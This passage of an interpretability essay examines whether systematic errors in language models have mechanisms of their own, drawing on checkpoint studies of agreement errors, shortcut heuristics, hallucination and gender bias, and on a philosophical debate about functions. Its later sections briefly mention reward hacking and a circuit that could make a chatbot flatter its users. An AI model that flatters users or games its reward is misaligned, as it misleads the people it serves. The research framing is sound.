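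Frequency still influences errors after training ends. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) reports that a fully trained BERT model made agreement errors in 3.2 per cent of natural sentences and 16.8 per cent of nonsense sentences with normal grammar. Its error rate was higher for subject-verb pairs that had never appeared together in its training data, and lower for more frequent verbs.

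*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* disputes the idea that models slowly grow out of their heuristics. On one test, a language model with 32 billion parameters scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The paper proposes that models keep switching between distinct circuits, some of which follow memorised or superficial patterns. If so, this is the best counterexample to the idea that researchers seldom explain errors in terms of circuits. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this explanation, since a small change in the balance between two circuits that are both present throughout could also turn most answers from right to wrong. An ablation at 2.19 trillion tokens would help to decide, because removing the circuit for the superficial pattern should restore most of the lost accuracy if the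 better circuit is still there.

### Fine-tuning runs that keep a heuristic

Some errors persist because a training run settles on the wrong solution. The clusters of text classifiers that Saphra used to argue for studying checkpoints come from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They fine-tuned the same BERT model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

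In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat". "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't, but a model that only checks whether the sentences share words will accept it. Models that score about equally well on ordinary test sentences can differ widely on a diagnostic set of pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

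Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of models by moving in a straight line from the weights of one to the weights of the other:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

At α = ½, for example, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. They then measured how far the loss rises above what the endpoints would suggest:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

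The barrier was small between two models that relied on shared words, and also between two models that avoided this trap. The loss rose and then fell between models of different kinds, as if they lay in separate valleys, which researchers call basins. Grouping the models by a version of this measure predicted their performance on the traps better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did, which had been a rival explanation.

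Most models in the larger basin still used a different heuristic. They took account of grammatical structure but tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete grammatical part of it. For example, such a model might classify "The dog barked" as following from "If the dog barked, the cat ran". The basin a run ends up in therefore helps determine which mistake the model makes, as well as whether it makes one.

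The checkpoints that Saphra cited come from a second task, in which models judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Models at the centre of the heuristic cluster stayed there, but those near its edge sometimes drifted towards the other cluster. The researchers infer that it may be possible to predict early in training which heuristic the final model will use.

Only the seed differed between runs, so chance must explain why one model relied on shared words and another did not. But chance doesn't explain why the heuristic was available at all. That presumably depends on the training sentences, which were the same in every run, so the experiment could not test it.

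The account also does not identify a mechanism. A barrier shows that two models differ, but not what either one computes. Barez and colleagues cite a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that models separated in this way must use different mechanisms, provided that networks differing only in the order of their neurons count as the same. If the conjecture is right, each basin has its own mechanism, but someone would still have to find the attention heads that compare the words, ablate them, and see whether the model stops accepting the trap sentences.

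### False answers about unknown people

The clearest case of an error appearing together with a capability is hallucination, in which a model confidently makes something up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the biographies expressed in varied wording. They tested the model on each person with wording it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

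The model learned in three stages. It first learned how common each attribute value was overall, such as how many people were born in Shanghai. Its performance then stayed flat at the best level achievable from these frequencies alone. Finally, it began to learn facts about particular people. The length of the flat period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

Earlier work on trained models suggests how such recall works:

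1. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name into a single representation.
2. MLP blocks use this representation to look up stored facts about the person.
3. Attention in the last layer picks out the fact that the sentence calls for.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was stuck until the attention part of this circuit formed. To test this, they saved one model's attention patterns at several checkpoints and made a new model use them as it trained from scratch. The new model had no flat period when it used patterns saved after the original model's flat period. When it used patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained network, probably because the early model had been attending to words such as "was born in" at the expense of the name.

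The model hallucinates when given a name that was not in its training data. The best prediction for such a name is to assign each birthplace a probability equal to its overall frequency, and the model did roughly that during the flat period. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its data, it became overconfident about unseen names too, although less confident than it was about names in the data.

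An invented example shows how much confident guessing can raise the loss. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that has learned nothing about any individual can give each birthplace a probability of 1 per cent, for a loss of about 4.6 nats. A model that puts 90 per cent on one guess and spreads the rest evenly has a higher average loss, about 6.8 nats, on people it has not learned about.

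The timing is well documented, and the researchers suggest that hallucinations may be the counterpart of accurate recall in current models. A plausible reason is that the lookup returns something for any name, since every name in training had facts attached to it. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment with borrowed attention patterns shows that the recall circuit speeds up the learning of true facts, but doesn't isolate how the network processes an unfamiliar name.

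The same study better explains where a second error arises. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The recall circuit's attention patterns changed very little, and a tiny network with no attention, trained on a simple memory task, showed the same rapid loss. These results suggest that the new facts overwrite those stored in the MLP blocks. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

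### Gendered occupations

van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, came closest to finding an internal part that an error depends on. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. Their standard was explicit: a word for an occupation should be equally associated with men and women. By this standard, a model that places "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man" is in error.

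A model must represent gender before it can misapply it. The researchers looked for such a representation in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words. At successive checkpoints, they trained a simple classifier to tell male from female words in pairs such as "son" and "daughter". The classifier reached about 93 per cent accuracy after three passes through the data. A single number in the list, which they call the gender unit, was useless for this task at first but later gave about 90 per cent accuracy on its own.

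The model settled on this unit about 30 per cent of the way through the first pass and concentrated the information there over several more passes. The unit mainly marked words as female. Information about male words stayed spread across the rest of the embedding, perhaps because the model treats male as the default.

The bias in 54 occupation words grew along with this representation. The researchers measured the bias in the embeddings and in the model's behaviour. To measure it in behaviour, they checked whether a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" was closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The two measures had a correlation of 0.6 at the end of training.

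"Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the data, became female-biased earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. The researchers suspect that frequency explains the difference, but "nurse" also appears more often near female words. They did not retrain the model on altered text to separate the two effects.

Across all the occupations, the bias at first correlated mainly with word frequency. Later it also correlated, at about 0.4, with the actual proportions of men and women in each job in the United States. The model had therefore become more biased if it should associate jobs equally with men and women, but in one respect more accurate if it should reflect the workforce.

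To test whether the representation caused the biased behaviour, van der Wal and colleagues found the direction in the embeddings that best separated male from female words and removed it from every word. They then repeated the process on the remaining gender information. Three rounds greatly reduced the bias in the trained model's behaviour and hardly affected its ability to predict text, but further rounds noticeably harmed that ability. The method worked much better at the end of training than after the first pass through the training data, when gender information was less concentrated.

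This is causal evidence, but how the embeddings affect the model's behaviour is still unclear. A single round reduced the female bias in the embeddings and slightly increased the male bias, yet in the model's behaviour it mainly reduced the male bias. The researchers say they have no satisfying explanation for this. The test is also imprecise, because it removes gender from "son" and "daughter" as well as from "nurse". It shows that the error depends on a feature the model also needs for ordinary English, but not how that feature became attached to occupations.

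### Where circuits are missing

The table grades the five cases by the same standard as the correct circuits.

| Case | Mechanism | Time | Cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tenses (Rumelhart and McClelland) | Shared weights, in outline | When the vocabulary grew | Training schedule | A later network with gradual growth |
| Agreement (Michaelov and Arnett) | Heuristics inferred from behaviour | Steps 128–512 for the nearest-noun phase | Word frequency and context length, not tested by retraining | Comparison of verbs and sentence types |
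| Shared words (Juneja and colleagues) | A basin in the loss surface | During fine-tuning | Random seed for differences between runs, data untested | Comparison of checkpoints, no intervention |
| Hallucination (Zucchet and colleagues) | Recall circuit known, its misuse inferred | When the model starts to learn facts | Suggested, not tested | Borrowed attention patterns, for recall only |
| Gendered occupations (van der Wal and colleagues) | A feature, without a circuit | Mostly the first few passes | Correlations with word statistics | Removal of the feature after training |

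On this evidence, the hypothesis mostly holds. All five errors have some developmental account, but researchers haven't shown which circuit produces any of them. The accounts provide better evidence of when an error arises in training than of what computes it. For the correct circuits, the mechanism was usually the strongest part of the account. Causes in the training data are poorly tested for both the errors and the correct circuits.

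Researchers have occasionally explained systematic errors, and five well-known cases are not a random sample. Bai and colleagues explained their network's failure at multiplication in terms of attention heads, though they found that the necessary mechanism was missing. The "Dursley" mistake comes from induction heads, which form a known and mostly useful circuit. Researchers have also studied, neuron by neuron, the heuristics that language models use for arithmetic.

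The lack of identified circuits for these errors partly reflects what researchers were looking for. Rumelhart and McClelland worked decades before current interpretability tools existed. Michaelov and Arnett say an advantage of their approach is that it produces interpretable explanations without analyzing model internals. Neither study is evidence that such circuits don't exist.

Over-regularisation and the early agreement errors may also be hard to trace by working backwards from the finished network, as researchers usually do, because these errors have largely disappeared by the end of training. Researchers would have to analyse an intermediate checkpoint instead. The Pythia checkpoints from the nearest-noun phase are public and allow a fairly clean test. If separate attention heads carry the nearest-noun heuristic, ablating them at step 512 should make the model prefer "is" almost everywhere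 again.

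## Do researchers choose behaviours that were likely to have clean explanations?

Researchers may have found fewer circuits for errors because few people have looked for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that current methods could trace the mechanisms behind 30 per cent of both correct behaviours and errors. If researchers study 50 correct behaviours and 5 errors, they should expect to find mechanisms for 15 correct behaviours and 1.5 errors. They would explain ten times as many correct behaviours as errors, even though both are equally easy to trace. There would also be a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of finding no mechanism for any of the five errors.

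If researchers study fewer errors, they will explain fewer of them, but the expected share of studied errors that they explain stays the same. In the rough count of survey studies above, about 8 of 20 capability studies identified a circuit or particular attention heads, and none of the 10 error studies did. If each error study had also had a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of all ten failing would be about 0.6 per cent. But most of those ten studies aimed to forecast or prevent bad behaviour, so they shouldn't all be counted as failed searches for a circuit.

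The share of behaviours explained can also differ because researchers pick correct behaviours that look easy. In the invented example, suppose they study only correct behaviours for which they can already guess an algorithm, and 60 per cent of these turn out to be traceable. They now find 30 mechanisms for correct behaviours and 1.5 for errors, and their success rate is twice as high for correct behaviours, even though the underlying populations of behaviours haven't changed. Whether this happens in practice depends on how researchers choose what to study.

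### Choosing the task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers say they chose this task, which they call indirect object identification, because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". The algorithm is to find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The model also gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 generated sentences.

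Errors will rarely pass the first of these tests. Anyone who understands a task can usually suggest an algorithm that gives the right answer, but they have to guess the rule behind a wrong answer from examples of the error.

Requiring good performance excludes errors more directly. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) write that circuit study is "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits". They therefore test each model only on tasks where it has reasonable accuracy, a practice they say follows earlier work. But a model can be reliable without being accurate. If it always matches the verb to the nearest noun, it gets every sentence wrong in which the nearest noun and the subject differ in number. The accuracy rule would exclude such a model, even though its behaviour is reliable enough to be worth studying by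 the reasoning Rai and colleagues give.

A stricter rule would exclude every prompt that the model answers wrongly. Wang and colleagues did not do this in their main measurements, which average over all the sentences they generated. Excluding those prompts would have made little difference, because the model preferred the wrong name in only about 7 sentences out of 1,000. Anything the network does only in those 7 will hardly affect the average.

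Automated methods for finding circuits rely on averages too. As Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, researchers estimate how much each connection between components matters for each example, average these estimates over the data set, and keep the top-ranked connections until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. The usual measure is faithfulness:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)],

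where *m* is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for an incorrect one, *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components ablated as well. Researchers generally ask for a value of at least 0.8. The value can exceed 1, which happens if the circuit does better at the task than the full model. So a circuit that leaves out whatever causes the mistakes loses nothing on this measure and may even gain.

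Good faithfulness scores can hide the fact that a circuit combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then looked for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The two tasks evidently use different mechanisms, because the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

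The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences, and found that each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. If a model's wrong answers come from a separate mechanism that acts on a few examples, a single averaged circuit might include or omit that mechanism without the researchers noticing.

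At least one study chose its task because the model sometimes fails at it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model's success rate was 79.7 per cent, far below the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported. Different prompts or a stricter test might explain the gap. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. The right name's average probability was 49 per cent, so a third word may often have had a similar or higher probability. If a stricter test explains the gap, the number of errors to study depends partly on the scoring rule.

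Researchers also select models. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers usually do not know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another random seed. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. Some of the heads that directly influenced its output did not attend to either name, which suggested to them that the behaviour was more complex there than in GPT-2 small, the model they explained in detail.

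### Finding the moment of formation

Most progress measures depend on a mechanism that someone has already worked out, so the earlier choice of which behaviours to explain also limits which ones can be tracked through training. These measures can't show when an error formed if its circuit is unknown.

Researchers can instead look for a sudden change in behaviour, but they need a score to plot. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports that earlier researchers chose a concept or skill in advance, measured it throughout training, and looked for abrupt changes. This method finds transitions only in things that someone has already thought to measure. Many benchmarks exist for skills, but a benchmark for a particular mistake exists only if someone has noticed the mistake.

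The average loss requires no such choice, but it is insensitive to anything rare. In another invented example, a behaviour matters for one token in 100,000. When the model learns it, the loss on that token falls by 2 nats, which means the correct token becomes about seven times as probable. The average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats, too little to notice on a curve that fluctuates from batch to batch. A mistake that raised the loss on the same token by 2 nats would be just as hard to notice. However, researchers can write a test for a rare skill from the description of the task, which they can't do for a rare error.

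### Which checkpoints are available

The available checkpoints also limit which behaviours researchers can study. Each Pythia model comes with 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, and a Stanford group has published ten models the size of GPT-2 small or medium, each with 600 checkpoints and a different random seed. All of these checkpoints come from pretraining on text.

These collections are adequate for studying agreement errors, and researchers have used Pythia to do so. They are much less useful for studying flattery or reward hacking, which Barez and colleagues trace mainly to post-training, because the checkpoints end before these behaviours develop. The availability of checkpoints therefore affects which errors researchers can study more than it favours correct behaviours in general, and it makes the errors that most concern people worried about safety harder to study.

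### A clean structure that misled researchers

Selecting for clean structures matters more because they are not always good explanations. Examples of clean structures that fall short include class-selective neurons in image classifiers, such as the cat neurons mentioned earlier.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity with an index:

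SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average activation for all the others. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else would score 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

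A neuron with a selectivity score near 1 isn't necessarily essential for recognising its class. When Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons in a fully trained ResNet-50 network, removing the most selective ones from the early and intermediate layers did less damage than removing neurons at random. The selective neurons mattered more than the others only in the last group of layers.

The checkpoints explain why the selective neurons exist at all. Selectivity rose steeply in every layer during the first epoch, then fell quickly in the early and intermediate layers over the next few epochs, without disappearing. Ablating the selective neurons did more harm in those first epochs than later. Ranadive and colleagues therefore regard the selective neurons in the finished network as a remnant of early training. They speculate that a network at the start of training behaves almost like a single linear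 layer, so all its layers learn the same crude shortcut together.

To test whether this early phase was useful, they added a penalty on selectivity to the loss. A strong penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy for as long as it lasted, but it did hardly any harm if it began after one epoch or later. So the neurons seem to help the network learn, although the finished network has little need of them. Saphra's essay on evidence in interpretability, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, describes how an experiment on a finished model can make a trait look unimportant even though the model relied on it to reach its final state, much as webbing might evolve for gliding before an animal has wings.

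Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing these neurons from developing improves performance. Ranadive and colleagues report that earlier studies sometimes found this, but in their own experiments a strong penalty from the start made the network worse, and a weak one made little difference. The strength and timing of the penalty probably account for much of the disagreement.

Class-selective neurons are also a reason to doubt the "explained" column. If researchers favour structures that are easy to describe, some of the 15 mechanisms in the invented example could be like these neurons, which correlate with a correct behaviour but contribute little to it. The real number of explained correct behaviours would then be smaller than the published one. In this case, developmental research is most successful at explaining why a network contains something it no longer needs.

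### Searches that do not start from a chosen behaviour

Some newer methods weaken the selection. Kangaslahti and colleagues want to find transitions without deciding in advance which skill to measure. They follow the loss on each token separately, then divide each change in it among different directions in weight space. For a token *x* and a direction *b*, the change between two checkpoints is roughly

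(slope of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*),

plus a correction for the curvature of the loss. Suppose that a training step lowers a token's loss by 0.3 nats along one direction and raises it by 0.3 along another. The token's ordinary loss doesn't change, but the two separate curves do. The method then groups tokens whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes.

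Researchers first tested splitting the loss by direction in parameter space on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could distinguish the digits of the answer by position, but not the skill of carrying a 1. Carries made up no more than about half of any group. When they split the losses by direction, carries made up 97 per cent of one group. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves showed a "hidden breakthrough", an abrupt improvement that begins after the average loss has flattened, but 35.5 per cent of the groups based on separate directions did.

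In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for various grammatical constructions that nobody had to choose beforehand, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

This method looks well suited to finding errors, but it discards much of the relevant evidence. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues remove every token whose loss rises along it, because they want only tokens that benefit from movement in that direction. On average, this removes about 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens in the addition experiment and 6,656 of the 12,600 from Wikipedia. A lasting error that forms along a direction would appear as such a rise. The discarded tokens would therefore be a sensible place to look for errors, though surely not all of them are errors, since a fall along one direction can offset a rise along another.

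One result suggests there may be something to find. Along one direction in the Wikipedia model, the loss on appositives (phrases such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, is large") moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises. This resembles the "Dursley" mistake, in which a change that helps on most tokens hurts on a few. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires very frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models.

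Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, avoided choosing a behaviour by training many models and studying all the behaviours that resulted. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets.
- The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened to match it.

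The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule. The training data contained no strings like this, so every model could reach at least 99 per cent accuracy with either rule. The researchers then tested each model on such strings to see which rule it had learned.

Most models followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small third group accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others. This is a systematic error under either rule, because the counting rule accepts all the unfamiliar strings and the nesting rule rejects them all. The models did not behave this way on familiar strings, where the heuristic would have misclassified half of the negative examples. The error appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay.

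Other one-layer models without weight decay ended up with the counting rule, but they often went through a phase during training in which their accuracy on the unfamiliar strings matched the heuristic's. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the network has learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. They did not isolate this circuit, but they found an error they had not set out to find, evidence of when it arises, and a condition that lets it persist, the absence of weight decay.

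In some models, certain attention heads distinguished the positions where too many brackets had closed from all the others. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. For one type of head, removing the attention pattern made the models worse at nesting, which supports the inference that these heads carry out the rule. For another, much more common type, removing the pattern made the models better, so these heads interfere with the rule even though they correlate with it.

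This result makes it harder to count explained behaviours. A researcher who studied one model and stopped at the attention pattern would have reported a neat mechanism for a correct behaviour, and would often have been wrong. Ablation on familiar strings would not have helped much, since it lowered accuracy there by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues conclude that internal patterns can predict behaviour without causing it. They repeated the prediction with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, and ablating the relevant heads made essentially no difference. These were all artificial tasks with rules the researchers knew beforehand, so the choice of task is still selective, even if the choice of behaviour is less so.

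### In defence of easy cases

Starting with tractable cases is normal scientific practice. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the use of model organisms in biology, where studying one convenient species closely leads to discoveries about many others. They argue that studying one narrow task in detail can likewise reveal features common to networks in general. Their own study supports this to some extent, since it found backup heads, which take over when the usual ones are ablated, and heads that make the correct answer less likely. Researchers who study errors need to know about both, because either could make an ablation misleading.

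Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find mistakes. Since the model identifies the right name partly by detecting which name occurs twice, it should make more errors when both do. They tested this with passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in an extra sentence, and end just before naming the person John gave the milk to. The model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the additional text alone did not cause the errors.

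The model still gets most of these passages right, so this isn't quite a systematic error. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the examples without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand the failure, because the heads that normally suppress the repeated name attend to the second "Mary" too, which their analysis of ordinary sentences did not cover. But the case shows how work on a correct behaviour can lead to an error that is already partly explained when it is found.

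The defence gives a convincing reason to start with behaviours that are likely to have clean explanations. But the published cases can't show how well errors can be explained in general, because nobody chose those cases to be representative.

### A sample that could tell the difference

To tell whether the gap comes from selection or a real difference, researchers would have to list the behaviours before looking inside the model. They could run an open model with public checkpoints on a large body of text and a range of tests, and group its consistent predictions. They would then draw at random from the consistently right groups and the consistently wrong ones, and spend the same effort explaining each.

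Circuit studies usually measure a model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative. A score for comparing correct behaviours with systematic errors should not depend on which answer is right, so studies could instead measure the model's preference for the answer it gives over the nearest competitor. This works equally well for both kinds of behaviour, and analysts could do some of the work without knowing which behaviours are errors.

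A random sample would show whether errors are harder to trace overall. If they are, the reason might be that errors are rarer or that the model is less confident when it makes them. A second sample should therefore pair each error with a correct behaviour that is about as frequent and consistent, and in which the model is about as confident. If researchers are equally successful at tracing errors and correct behaviours in this sample, that would favour selection on these properties as the explanation. A remaining gap would suggest that something else about errors makes them harder to trace. Matching the pairs on whether a person can state the algorithm in advance would be a mistake, because errors may differ from correct behaviours in this respect, and matching could hide the difference the study is meant to detect.

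Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing collection of cases. If methods could trace 30 per cent of correct behaviours but only 10 per cent of errors, the study would need about 60 behaviours of each kind, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 30 and 15 per cent, it would need about 120 of each. Researchers would also have to publish every search that found nothing, because otherwise nobody could calculate a success rate.

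## Does an error have a mechanism of its own?

Even in a fair sample, errors might be harder to trace because of what the word "mechanism" means. The heart is a mechanism for pumping blood, and although it can develop heart disease, hardly anyone would call it a mechanism for heart disease. If the same is true of circuits in neural networks, researchers will find circuits for correct behaviour and describe errors as what happens when those circuits fail.

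### The argument from function

The argument has four steps:

1. To identify a mechanism, researchers have to say what it is for. Its parts are whatever contributes to that.
2. An error is a failure to do what something is for.
3. Nothing in the network is for failing.
4. So there is no mechanism for the error. To explain it, researchers must refer to the mechanism for the correct behaviour and say why it didn't do its job.

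Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, defends the biological version of this view. Myasthenia gravis causes paralysis by disrupting certain receptors in the muscles. Garson says that these receptors are mechanisms for muscle contraction, and that paralysis results when the disease stops them from performing that function. Part of his evidence is that biologists describe mechanisms as breaking down or being hijacked by drugs, which makes sense only if the mechanisms are supposed to do something in particular.

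He also argues on practical grounds that an organ can fail in many more ways than it can work, so it is more efficient to learn the few working mechanisms and derive the failures from them. In an embryo, for example, the neural tube folds to form the brain and spinal cord. Incomplete folding causes several disorders, including spina bifida. Someone who knows how the tube normally folds can ask what happens if folding fails at one end or the other, and might predict a disorder that nobody has studied yet.

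Some errors in language models fit this pattern. Once Olsson and colleagues understood induction heads, they could explain the "Dursley" mistake with little extra work. Wang and colleagues used their name-completion circuit to find passages that mislead the model. People naturally classify such results as findings about the circuit for the correct behavior, so explained errors look rarer than they are.

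This can't account for most of the asymmetry, though. Researchers have followed five errors through training in some detail, but they know the circuit for the corresponding correct behaviour only in the case of hallucination. They can't explain the other four as failures of a well-understood mechanism.

Garson's argument is about what a finished explanation contains, so it does not require anyone to study correct behaviour first. He points out that researchers attributed prion diseases to proteins before they knew which mechanisms the proteins disrupted, and that neuroscientists have long damaged brains to learn what the parts do.

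### Mechanisms for whatever happens

Many philosophers use a broader definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. This "minimal" definition leaves out function to allow for mechanisms that serve no purpose. If the phenomenon is a wrong answer, the mechanism is whatever produces it. The usual definition of a circuit, as connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, doesn't mention a purpose either.

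Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, still ties mechanisms to functions but makes function depend on what interests the observer. Someone who studies drug addiction can then treat addiction as the thing to explain and look for its mechanism. Garson objects that scientists don't talk this way even when they want a system to fail. Toxicologists who develop pesticides describe them as disrupting an insect's normal functions, rather than describing the insect as a mechanism for absorbing poison.

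That is a fair point about language, but a failure can still have parts and activities of its own. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson (2026) argues that diseases have underlying mechanisms and gives the example of multiple sclerosis. Immune cells attack the sheath that insulates nerve fibres and recruit more immune cells, and the damage impairs signalling in the nerves. This explains why patients lose vision and why drugs that suppress the immune system often help. Garson could call this a breakdown of normal immunity, but a doctor who knew only how healthy nerves conduct signals would not know what was attacking them. Likewise, knowing how a network matches a verb to its subject doesn't reveal which rule it follows when it gets the verb wrong.

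The practical argument is also weaker for systematic errors because they recur, even though failures in general may vary endlessly. Pythia models of several sizes passed through the same wrong preferences on agreement, and most of the text classifiers that Juneja and colleagues trained fell into one of two clusters. It is reasonable to look for something in the network that produces errors this regular.

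### The argument from training

How networks learn provides a stronger reason to expect such a thing. Gradient descent responds to the average loss over many examples. Suppose that *w* is the strength with which some component influences the output, ℓ_x is the loss on an input *x*, and p_x is how often that input occurs. Training tends to strengthen the component when

Σ p_x · (dℓ_x / dw) < 0,

which means that a stronger component would lower the loss on average.

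Take a component that favours the verb form matching the nearest noun. Suppose, with invented figures, that strengthening it a little lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on the 95 per cent of sentences where this gives the right verb, and raises it by 0.2 nats on the other 5 per cent. The average change is

0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.2 = −0.0375.

Training will strengthen the component, even though each sentence it gets wrong raises the loss four times as much as each sentence it gets right lowers it. A component that was right on every sentence would grow by the same process. No separate process builds mechanisms for errors, so true and false outputs need the same kind of explanation: which circuit produces them, when it formed, and how it lowered the loss.

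Biderman and colleagues cite two findings that fit this account. In one, the syntactic complexity of the training data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. In the other, language models acquired, early in training, a subnetwork that predicts each word from the one before it. Such a subnetwork would often be right, but it would also favour the incorrect "is" after "the keys to the cabinet".

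The argument explains why a heuristic forms, but not why it stays. The sentences that the component gets wrong still contribute to the gradient, and they push the network towards a rule that can handle them. The heuristic might stay because these sentences are too rare or because the better rule is too hard to reach by small steps. Explaining a lasting error therefore includes explaining why training didn't correct it, which is usually unnecessary for a correct circuit. This is a modest reason to expect errors to be harder to explain.

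The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Garson allows that a thing's function may be whatever past selection favoured it for. Training favours components that lower the loss, although it isn't natural selection. If that is enough to give components functions, the nearest-noun heuristic's function is to match the verb to the nearest noun, and it still does this when it produces a wrong verb. Garson notes that an unplugged blender isn't broken, just in an unsuitable environment, and the same is true of the heuristic.

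Garson argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that an exact copy of a person, formed by chance, would have a heart that pumped blood but no mechanism for pumping, because the copy would lack the right history. On this view, researchers may need the training history to say what a circuit is for.

### Which errors have a mechanism to trace

| Why the network errs | Is there a mechanism for the error? | What researchers can trace |
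|---|---|---|
| It never formed the mechanism it needs | No, on either definition, though something still produces the wrong output | The absence, by comparison with a network that succeeds |
| It kept a heuristic | Yes on the minimal definition; otherwise, a working mechanism in an unsuitable place | The heuristic's circuit and why it persisted |
| Other components outweigh a sound mechanism | Yes on the minimal definition; otherwise, interference with the sound mechanism | Both sets of components and the balance between them |
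| Its training rewarded the wrong thing | Yes on the minimal definition; otherwise, it depends on whose purpose counts | The circuit and the reward that favoured it |

Wrongly rewarded behaviour may have a mechanism of its own, by the same reasoning Garson applies to cancer. Some tumours become resistant to immune therapy by changing which proteins they produce during treatment. Garson accepts that this resistance has a mechanism because resistance has a function for the tumour, though not for the patient. Similarly, a circuit that makes a chatbot flatter its users could have a function relative to the ratings that trained it, even though the chatbot's designers never wanted flattery.

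Only the missing mechanism leaves nothing to find by searching for a circuit responsible for the failure.

### Why an absence needs a comparison

A network that can't multiply has no circuit for multiplication, and that absence can cause its wrong products. The 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that biological mechanisms often work by removing or preventing something. But the network also lacks countless things that don't explain the error, such as a circuit for chess, so researchers need a way to tell which absence caused it.

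A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds its account on the philosopher Peter Lipton's "Difference Condition", which says, roughly, that the answer must cite a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other. The paper distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where both happened. With two trained networks, researchers can ask why one failed but the other succeeded, and the answer can't be anything the networks have in common.

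### How one network learned to multiply

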